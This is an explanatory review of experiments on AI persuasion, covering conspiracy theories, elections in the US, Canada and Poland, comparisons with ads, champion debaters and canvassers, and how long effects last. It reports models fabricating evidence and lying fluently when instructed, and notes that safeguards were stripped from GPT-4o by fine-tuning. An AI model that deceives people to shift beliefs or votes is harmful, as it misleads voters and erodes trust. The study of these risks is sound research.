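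The fourth experiment tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. Although Claude was the most persuasive, the researchers rated 41% of its claims for the theories false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points.

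Participants in this experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude and by Grok each raised it by only about 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. People may entertain a strange idea in private but worry about looking foolish if they repeat it.

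GPT-5.2's behavior shows that a company can build a capable model that usually won't promote conspiracy theories. But such safeguards restrain only people who use the model through the company. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had already removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards by fine-tuning it for the first experiment.

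## AI conversations in real elections and against campaign advertisements

The British participants discussed policies, many of which they had probably never thought much about. Voters usually have firmer opinions about the candidates in a national election, so those opinions are probably harder for a chatbot to change. Campaigns would also want to know whether a chatbot persuades voters more effectively than the advertisements they already buy.

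### What campaigns usually achieve

Campaigns change very few votes. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and found that the average effect on vote choice in American general elections was close to zero. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 experiments in which survey respondents watched political ads, and the ads shifted vote choice by less than one percentage point. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, also say a realistic effect of advertising is below one point, though they note this can matter in a close race.

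The ad experiments are a fairer comparison for the chatbot experiments than Kalla and Broockman's figure, because both kinds of experiment rely on forced exposure. Kalla and Broockman's figure also reflects how hard it is to get voters' attention.

### Three national elections

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during three election campaigns. In late August and early September 2024, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans, who rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, and discussed it for three rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump.

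The chatbot had information on how each person planned to vote and how likely they were to turn out, and instructions to be polite and fact-based. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI but described it as neutral and non-judgemental, even though it was trying to change their preference. People might be more guarded with a chatbot that they knew belonged to a campaign.

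The Cornell University press release *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Conversations about the candidates' personal qualities had less effect.

People also changed how they said they would vote. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. All of these figures compare answers before and after the conversation, because everyone talked to one of the two chatbots, which left no control group.

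The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. This time they moved participants who opposed their candidate by about 10 points on the preference scale, and about 10% of those participants changed their vote choice. David Rand, a senior author, called this "a shockingly large effect".

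The researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. An experiment on a less familiar question fits this explanation. In the week before Massachusetts voted on legalizing psychedelic drugs, 501 residents discussed the proposal with a chatbot, and their support shifted by more than 10 points.

The American chatbot had to win people over to its candidate and also discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. It might therefore tell a Harris supporter that Trump was the better choice and also give them reasons to stay at home. The researchers list this mixed message as another possible reason for the smaller American effect.

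In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Lin's team also compared opening messages from 12 models, and the pro-Trump messages again contained more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris ones. The errors didn't seem to help, since the pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one.

Some of the accuracy ratings are debatable. The AI fact-checker marked down a claim that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had led to strong growth, because much of that growth continued a trend from the Obama years. That claim is more one-sided than false. The fact-checker also marked down a claim that Harris had been unwavering on health care and immigration, because she had changed some of her positions.

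### Arguing without facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. These chatbots were much less persuasive, which the researchers took as proof that facts are central to how AI persuades. They argue that this contradicts a popular theory in psychology that partisans ignore facts that don't suit them.

In the reports that *Nature* published with the article, one referee doubted this test. The instructions banned rationality, critical thinking and counterevidence as well as facts. The referee called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing" and asked what a chatbot following them could possibly say.

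The researchers replied with examples, including one in which the chatbot compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener, without mentioning any policy. Their analysis showed that the ban had almost eliminated facts but had also greatly reduced attempts to answer objections. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot is more persuasive when it gives reasons than when it relies on metaphors, but not how much of the difference comes from facts alone.

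Two other changes to the chatbots in Poland made no significant difference. One group were told to use arguments that would appeal to all voters instead of tailoring them, and another got no advice on how to persuade. The estimated loss from removing the advice was 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.3 to a gain of 2.7. An experiment this imprecise couldn't detect a benefit from personalization as small as the 0.43 points in the British experiments.

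### Four times as persuasive as an ad?

According to Waldron, the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters was about four times the effect of ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. This compares the chatbot's best American result with the average ad. The fourfold ratio implies an ad effect of about 1 point, so the pro-Trump chatbot, at 1.51 points, was only about one and a half times as persuasive as the average ad. Vargiu and Nai put the average chatbot effect in the United States at 2 to 3 points.

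The difference also looks smaller when measured in votes. Harris's share of the vote was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The chatbots supported opposing candidates, so if they were equally effective, each accounts for about 1.5 points. The same calculation for Trump's share gives 1.1 points. Both figures are higher than the usual estimate of 1 point for ads, but much less than four times as high.

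A referee asked Lin and colleagues to tone down a claim that chatbots were "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads", because the referee thought the effects would shrink after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers correctly pointed out that such corrections change the threshold for significance, not the size of the effect. But the request was still sensible, since the researchers conceded in their reply that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of ads, particularly in the American election.

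A better objection is that nobody in these experiments watched an ad, as Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The earlier ad experiments used different people and surveys, so an ad might have done better or worse with Lin's participants. Testing chatbots and ads in the same survey avoids this problem, and Kalla's group at Yale had already done that.

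### Chatbots level with campaign videos

Chen and colleagues surveyed 10,417 people across two experiments. In the first, in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that public colleges charge residents of their state. The researchers compared it with a three-minute video of a teacher who described excellent students too poor to attend college because of their immigration status. They chose this video because it had worked very well in an earlier study.

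The video and the chatbot each moved opinions by roughly 9 points on a 0–100 scale. In half of the conversations, Claude pretended to be Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, but this made no difference.

Campaigns rarely get three minutes of a person's attention, so the second experiment, in March 2025, used campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added two issues. The chatbot and the ads argued for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, and against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

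The chatbot did a little better than the ads on immigration and the minimum wage, and clearly worse on transgender rights. On average, they did equally well on the yes/no measure, and the ads did better on the five-point scale by the equivalent of 1.5 points out of 100. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were no more persuasive than the ads that campaigns already run, though they estimated that chatbots might be cheaper per persuaded voter.

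The ads in this survey shifted the opinions of 10 to 19 people in a hundred, many times the usual effect of ads on votes. Opinions about a single policy, measured right after a message about it, are evidently much easier to shift than a choice between two presidential candidates, so comparing a chatbot's result on immigration with the one-point benchmark for votes would be a mistake.

### Newer chatbots move ahead

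Chen, Kalla and Le tried again with newer models and 19,145 people in two experiments. In August 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The table shows how many more people per hundred took the persuader's side than in the control group, alongside the March results.

| Issue | Chatbot, March | Ad, March | Chatbots, August | Ad, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition | 20.3 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
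| Minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 5.9 (borrowed) |
| Transgender rights | 6.0 | 9.8 | not tested | not tested |

The chatbots now had a clear lead on immigration. People assigned to a chatbot were slightly more likely to quit the survey than those assigned to the ad, but the difference of one or two in a hundred was too small to explain the gap. All four models beat the ad, from Claude at 22.4 to Grok at 18.8.

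The minimum wage result rests on much weaker evidence. Because of a technical fault, the people who should have seen the ad saw a blank page. The researchers moved them into the control group and used the ad's effect from the March experiment instead. The August participants were more liberal and more Democratic than the March participants, so the researchers gave more weight to March participants who resembled the August group. This cut the ad's estimated effect from 9.7 to 5.9.

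Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead would be 3.9 points instead of 7.7. The reported standard error of the ad's effect also fell by half, from 1.6 to 0.8 points, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. The comparison also has a milder version of the problem that the three researchers saw in Lin's, since the ad's audience came from another experiment, though the surveys were nearly identical.

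The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, each of which argued against the participant's existing opinion. Claude again did best, moving 18.7 people in a hundred, and Grok again did worst, moving 11.8. This experiment didn't include an ad, so the only direct evidence that newer chatbots are more persuasive than ads is the August result for one video on one issue.

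The chatbots in November were more successful when they argued for the liberal side. Claude persuaded 31% of opponents of in-state tuition to support it, but only 7% of supporters to stop supporting it. The opponents and supporters were different people, so the gap may reflect who was easier to persuade rather than which side the models argued better.

### Why the result changed

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in AI's general abilities have made it substantially more persuasive. On immigration, though, the chatbots' yes/no result was identical in March and August. They overtook the ad because the ad's result fell from 19.1 to 13.5, even though it was the same 43-second video both times.

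The chatbots' improvement explains more of the reversal when measured on the five-point scale. With that scale converted to 0–100, the chatbots' effect rose from 11.9 to 14.2 points while the ad's fell from 12.8 to 10.4, so each change accounted for about half of the reversal. Among Claude models alone, the effect rose more, from 11.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 15.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.

To tell whether chatbots improved between March and August, we need to know why the ad did worse. If the August participants were harder to persuade about immigration, perhaps because they were different people or because the political debate had moved on, then a chatbot that still persuaded 20 in 100 of them must have improved. But if the ad was lucky in March, chatbots may have been ahead all along. A drop this large would happen by chance less than one time in 50, so luck is unlikely to be the whole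 explanation, but it could easily be part of it.

The chatbots' instructions also differed. In the older experiments, the prompts were based heavily on training materials for door-to-door canvassers. Claude was told to listen and to show compassion and vulnerability, and the first experiment limited each reply to 60 words. In August, half of the chatbots were simply told to persuade, and the other half to use plenty of information. In the British experiments, a prompt based on deep canvassing was 3.5 points less persuasive than a plain one, so dropping the canvassing advice could explain most or all of Claude's improvement.

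Without a word limit, the chatbots also wrote more. The median chatbot wrote 281 words per conversation in March and 614 in August. Length doesn't explain the differences between models very well, although more words leave room for more arguments. In November, GPT-5 wrote 1,096 words in a typical conversation and Gemini 3 wrote 562, but their effects were almost the same, at 15.6 and 14.7 people in a hundred. Claude wrote 769 words and had a larger effect than either.

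The most likely explanation is a mixture of better instructions, longer replies, better models and some luck in March. Chen, Kalla and Le changed the instructions, reply length and models at the same time, so their data can't show how much each contributed. They could have found out by including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its old prompt in the August experiment.

A chatbot's clear win over an ad may partly reflect the extra time it had. The chatbots had up to 500 seconds with each person, while the ad lasted 43 seconds. A three-minute video tied with Claude in December 2024. No experiment has yet compared a current chatbot with an equally long video, or with the same ad shown several times, as campaigns usually do.

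### A second test of the information prompt

The August and November experiments also tested a main British finding, that chatbots persuade better when told to give many facts. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information prompt that had added 2.26 points in Britain, but it had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. In August, it did slightly worse on immigration, at 19.6 people in a hundred against 21.0, and slightly better on the minimum wage, at 13.9 against 13.3.

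These averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows the effect of each prompt in people per hundred, averaged over both issues.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
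| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The loss for GPT-4.1 is too large to be explained by chance, and GPT-5 then lost even more. The smaller differences in November are very uncertain.

The results again differ slightly on the five-point scale. With that scale converted to 0–100, the information prompt in August added 2.2 points for Claude and 2.9 for Gemini, about as much as in Britain. It added 0.8 points for Grok and subtracted 2.4 for GPT-4.1. The British result therefore held for two of the four models, and GPT-4.1 lowered the average.

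It isn't clear why the prompt hurt OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had both gained from it in Britain. The researchers couldn't examine what GPT-4.1 wrote, because another technical fault had stopped the survey from saving the model's conversations.

The researchers had transcripts from the November experiment. They used one AI model to suggest ten strategies that might explain the differences in persuasiveness, and another to rate how strongly each of 4,790 conversations used them. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed much more in conversations where the chatbot suggested taking action, such as calling a state representative or signing a petition. GPT-5 suggested action unusually often with the plain prompt, which might be why it was so persuasive.

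But the ratings can't show whether the chatbot's behavior influenced people's views or responded to them. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has just agreed with it, and more likely to argue with someone who hasn't. The second pattern would explain why argumentative conversations were associated with smaller changes. Chen, Kalla and Le acknowledge this problem and describe the analysis as exploratory.

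These results don't necessarily conflict with the losses in Canada and Poland, where chatbots couldn't use facts. A chatbot with no facts has little to persuade people with, but one that already has a few good facts may gain little from 20 more. The extra facts may even displace something more persuasive. The American experiments also covered only two issues, compared with about 700 in Britain. Both American issues are long-running disputes, so many people will already have heard the main statistics.

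## AI against expert human persuaders

Advertisements can't respond to the reader, so a chatbot that is more persuasive than an advertisement might still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Most direct comparisons between AI and human persuaders up to 2025 used amateurs, and their results conflicted. In a much larger set of experiments that appeared in June 2026, language models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing opinions in text conversations.

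### Seven studies without a winner

Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments up to May 2025 that directly compared persuasion by language models with persuasion by people. Of 112 papers, seven met their criteria. Together, these seven included 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations (SD) more persuasive than people, with an interval from 0.05 SD less persuasive to 0.09 SD more.

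The 12 results behind that average vary a lot, and the researchers estimate that 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. One likely reason is that the human side of the comparison was different in each study. Nearly half of the participants, 8,411, came from the Yale experiments, which compared Claude with campaign videos and ads. Another study compared GPT-3's messages with a public health authority's vaccine messages, and in the GPT-4 debates the humans were Prolific workers typing under a time limit. We can't tell from an average over all of these whether a model would beat a good human persuader in conversation.

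Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether the model, format and topic explained the variation. None made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the real variation. AI did better against humans in conversations than in static messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses these results to explain why newer studies, which use the best models in live conversation, find AI outperforming humans.

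The analysis is too fragile for that. It estimates six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit the data too closely. Every GPT-3 result came from static messages, every Claude result came from conversations, and only GPT-4 appeared in both formats. The combined analysis also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4 and GPT-4 above Claude 3, roughly the reverse of what their abilities would suggest.

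### Claude against paid amateurs

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid its human persuaders for success. In the study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the website randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they were arguing for.

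Claude's instructions allowed it to lie, and it lied fluently. It told one quiz taker that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. A human persuader with the same task said that Darwin's ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). The website picked the persuader's side at random, so someone who ignored the persuader would still choose that side half the time. Measured against that 50% baseline, Claude shifted about 17.5 answers in a hundred and the humans about 10, a larger relative gap than the raw percentages suggest.

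People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with humans.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 by the tenth question. Almost all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude less often after they had stayed confident of a right answer despite its arguments (60% of the time, down from 73%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. People seem to have trusted Claude more than the humans at first, then lost that extra trust once they caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

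Liu and colleagues looked in the text for an explanation of Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally". When the researchers analyzed several features together, only these words significantly accounted for part of the advantage. The analysis was unplanned and correlational, so the words may have just accompanied some other persuasive feature of Claude's style.

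A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a weaker result. Quiz takers followed its advice 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the humans on the same types of question, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). DeepSeek was better than the humans at misleading people. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so these comparisons use the humans from the first experiment.

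A quiz also differs a lot from politics, because few people care whether Darwin's ship was the Beagle and they lose nothing by taking a stranger's word for it. The result mostly shows that Claude sounded more knowledgeable than paid amateurs.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much better human persuaders. With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

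The first three experiments had much the same design as the 2025 British experiments and used ten policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The AI side included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments.

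The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader. The first were ordinary people from Prolific. The second were winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, which the researchers held for this purpose and preregistered separately. The third were debaters who had competed at world championships, and the fourth were 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

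The experts could research the issues in advance, and the best performers could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. Each debater held about five practice conversations with real participants before the first experiment but did not learn how persuasive they had been.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
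| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters did 3.6 points better than ordinary people when both were measured against AI, but AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group (5.4 to 8.5), so the models they competed against moved opinions by nearly 13 points.

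With only nineteen canvassers, a few unusually weak ones could make the whole group look bad, even if the group held a thousand conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for this by including each persuader's skill in their statistical model, which widens the margin of error. The interval for AI's lead over the canvassers was still 4.3 to 7.5 points.

In the first two experiments, people were slightly more likely to quit if they had been matched with a human. The researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive. They also found no sign that the human persuaders got tired and argued worse as they went on.

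### Coaching and a speed limit

After the debaters lost, the researchers gave them a coaching tool for the second experiment. It let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their own conversations. The tool did not significantly improve their persuasiveness.

The researchers then made one group of models match the debaters' average message length (about 51 words) and reply time (about 92 seconds). Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points.

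The delay was simple to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit, and some consistently wrote too much. The researchers solved this by adjusting the limit every day:

today's target = (51 − *p* × *m*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected and *m* is the model's average message length so far. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Averaging 45 words over the remaining 60% brings the overall average back to 51. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than the debaters'.

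The slowed AI lost most of its earlier lead. Its measured lead was zero, but it might have been a point or two better or worse than the debaters, because the experiment couldn't reliably detect so small a difference. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group. By Lehr's rule of thumb, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points. The smallest detectable difference was probably a little larger because the conversations came from a limited number of debaters.

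The failure of coaching makes sense if speed was the problem. Watching an AI can teach a debater which arguments work, but not how to type several times faster. The experiment doesn't show whether message length or delay mattered more, because the researchers changed both together.

### The number of facts

The limits on length and speed cut the average number of fact-checkable claims in an AI conversation from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of AI's advantage. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. After the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between humans and AI was no longer significant.

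Participants' ratings of the AI changed in a similar way. When the researchers slowed it down, ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned from it each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by 6 or 7. Participants also found the slower AI more human, but that evidently didn't make up for its giving fewer facts.

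The 2025 experiments linked claim density to persuasion among chatbots, but not among people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher said it was an open question why facts made chatbots more persuasive but not humans. She suspected that people see humans as more fallible. The newer data suggest that this difference may not exist. Groups of human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, but they couldn't make nearly as many as the AI.

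This evidence is still weaker than the 89% figure suggests, because the figure compares the averages of a handful of groups, and averages line up much more neatly than individual conversations do. Champion debaters probably use more facts than ordinary people, but they are also better at answering objections. The speed limit is the best evidence for the theory because the researchers imposed it at random, but an AI limited to 51 words per message has less room to explain itself or respond to everything the other person said, as well as less room for facts.

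On these policy issues, whether the claims were true made hardly any difference to how much people changed their views. Accuracy varied widely enough to test this, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so. This result fits the British experiments of 2025, which found no extra benefit from false claims, and it means that inaccuracy didn't make persuaders much less persuasive either.

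A conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes contains a new one about every 23 seconds, and most people can't judge a statistic on benefit spending that quickly. In the quiz, people became more wary of Claude after it argued for an answer they knew was wrong, but they may not notice false claims on subjects they know less about. Costello and colleagues found that people whom a chatbot had tried to talk into a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than people it had tried to talk out of one.

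### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. The researchers worked with Appco UK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 Appco canvassers, talked to Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral conversation. Afterwards, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

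Claude's prompt told it to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. The researchers chose this over the usual instruction to give many facts because an earlier study had found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

Claude raised the share of the £1 bonus that people donated by 14.7 percentage points, or nearly 15 pence per person, and was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The first version of the paper, from June, also put Claude clearly ahead, with estimated effects of 17.2 points for Claude and 6.4 for the canvassers compared with the control group, a gap of 10.8 points (6.4 to 15.1).

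In that first version, Claude increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated Claude higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six that its prompt hadn't mentioned. Claude may have used them all better, but people who like a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly, so these ratings are weak evidence of which technique worked.

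Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the paper overstates this result because the donations were fractions of a pound. The objection is fair, since the charity's earlier donors had given the firm's canvassers about £36 on average, and people may be much more careful with £36 of their own money than with a £1 bonus they have just received. A large part of a canvasser's job is also getting people to enter their bank details, which participants here didn't have to do.

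Even so, the experiment answers a common criticism of persuasion research, that people will say anything on a rating scale, because giving up even 15 pence costs them something. It is also harder to attribute AI's lead over the canvassers to their unfamiliarity with the subject. Few canvassers have practiced arguing about returning museum objects to other countries, but these canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years.

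### What "superhuman" means here

The experiments found that the best AI models of early 2026 were more persuasive on average than any group of experts the researchers recruited. They tested a narrow task, a 15-minute text conversation with a stranger who was paid to take part. The models were "superhuman" at this task if the word means better than expert humans, as it usually does for chess programs.

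The term "superhuman" fits less well if it means better at persuasion in general. Linch describes four levels of ability: an ordinary person, an ordinary professional at their own job, the best people in the world and something beyond them. Despite the expert experiments, Linch places current AI between the first two levels. This is partly because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention and creating new ideologies, and partly because AI has had so little visible influence outside experiments. Based on the same results, Tadepalli calls AI superhuman "on paper", but also finds no sign of this in the world.

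AI's lack of influence is weak evidence about its ability to persuade, though, because even a brilliant persuader will change few minds if nobody listens. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes the ability to persuade people from real influence over them. Linch's point about the range of skills is stronger, because nobody in these experiments had to earn a stranger's trust over several months or persuade a hostile committee.

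The format also put the humans at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from pasting in AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Someone who argues online for a living would keep a file of prepared answers and statistics to paste from. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans down, and AI's advantage seems to have come from speed.

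Many of the experts were also not used to working by typing. The debaters' 51 words in 92 seconds come to about 33 words a minute, including time to read and think. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater who could talk might fit several times as many facts into the same conversation, although an AI with a voice would be quick too. Appearance and rapport might also help humans face to face, but perhaps not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled listening over video added nothing.

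The experiments' participants didn't know the AI or the humans trying to persuade them, just as voters usually don't know the canvasser or campaign worker who contacts them. The results may not apply to persuaders people already know. Many people are influenced most by those they trust, such as a friend, a priest or a union representative, who can be believed without citing dozens of facts.

Even the slowed AI matched coached champions, so its arguments were about as good per word as theirs. A campaign that uses AI has no reason to make it wait 92 seconds or keep its messages short, so the AI's full lead is the relevant one wherever people are willing to read and reply. The opinion changes produced by both human and AI persuaders had faded considerably within months.

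The expert experiments partly restore the claim that made headlines after the GPT-4 debates. AI was more persuasive than people, including people far more skilled at persuasion than Prolific workers, and the evidence is now much stronger. In the newer experiments, the models were instructed to provide information, and their advantage came mostly from how much they provided. This differs from the popular explanation of the earlier result, which was that AI exploited what it knew about its target.

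Because AI's advantage lies in how much it writes, it should be largest, and most concerning, with people who will read long replies for fifteen minutes. It should shrink quickly with people who skim the first message and close the window. If AI's strength were psychological insight instead, people could do little to resist it except hide their data.

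## How long the attitude change lasts

Almost all the effects described so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a message or conversation. Several teams followed up with participants weeks or months later. In the experiments on political opinions, roughly half or more of the effect had usually disappeared after about a month, and in the longest follow-up, about a seventh remained after five to ten months.

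### What a recontact can show

In a recontact, researchers ask the same people the same questions again. The control group matters even more at this stage, because weeks of news and other people's arguments will have influenced everyone's attitudes.

A later survey also helps to rule out politeness as an explanation, because after a month people are less likely to remember or care which answer the researcher wanted. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also disguised the second survey. First, 811 Americans discussed aid to Ukraine with GPT-4o, which tried to move one group towards a middle position. About a month later, Walter invited them back under a different researcher name, with a redesigned website and extra questions on other subjects. The effect was still statistically significant among the 70.1% who took part. Its size is a little doubtful, because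 the control group's chatbot was instructed to make people more confident in their existing views.

The main danger is dropout. Far more people leave the study between two surveys than during a conversation. If the people the chatbot annoyed are the least likely to return, the remaining effect will look larger than it is.

About a third of participants in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues didn't answer the second survey, five weeks later: 32% of the control group, 35% of those who had talked to a chatbot and 36% of those who had watched the teacher's video. Reassuringly, the people who returned had held similar views before the experiment, whichever group they were in. Evening out the return rates would mean removing about 4% of the returning control group. In a rough worst case, those people would all be at the very bottom of a 0–100 scale on which the average was 40, and removing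 them would raise the control group's average by about 1.6 points. The chatbot's effect after five weeks was about 5 points, so most of it would remain.

Dropout can also distort estimates of how much of an effect lasts. If the people who return for the follow-up were easier or harder to persuade than those who don't, comparing their later answers with everyone's immediate answers mixes up decay with a change in who is answering. The safest method is to calculate both the immediate and the later effect from the people who returned.

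### How much remained

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory with evidence chosen for each person, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. The conversations about the conspiracy theory reduced belief by about 20%, and in the first experiment the effect was still present after ten days and after two months.

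Political opinions have mostly been less durable. The table puts that result beside the recontacts from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Experiment | Outcome | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | about 20% lower | about 20% lower | nearly all, according to the original article |
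| British conversations, GPT-4o | Policy views, 0–100 | 1 month | about 10 points | about 4 points | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | Immigration views, 1–5 | 5 weeks | 0.363 points | 0.206 points | 57% |
| Same chatbot | In-state tuition, yes/no | 5 weeks | 15.5 people in 100 | 6.9 people in 100 | 45% |
| Same experiment, video | Immigration views, 1–5 | 5 weeks | 0.349 points | 0.196 points | 56% |
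| Lin and colleagues | Preferred candidate, 0–100 | 1 month | 2 to 3 points in the US | about a third of that | about a third |
| Expert experiments, AI | Policy views, 0–100 | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Expert experiments, humans | Policy views, 0–100 | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that 36% of the attitude change lasted in one round of the British conversations and 42% in the other. The points in the table follow from the 41% advantage they report for GPT-4o's conversations over its static message. The figure for Lin's experiments comes from Vargiu and Nai, who thought it answered the objection that such shifts are too volatile to matter.

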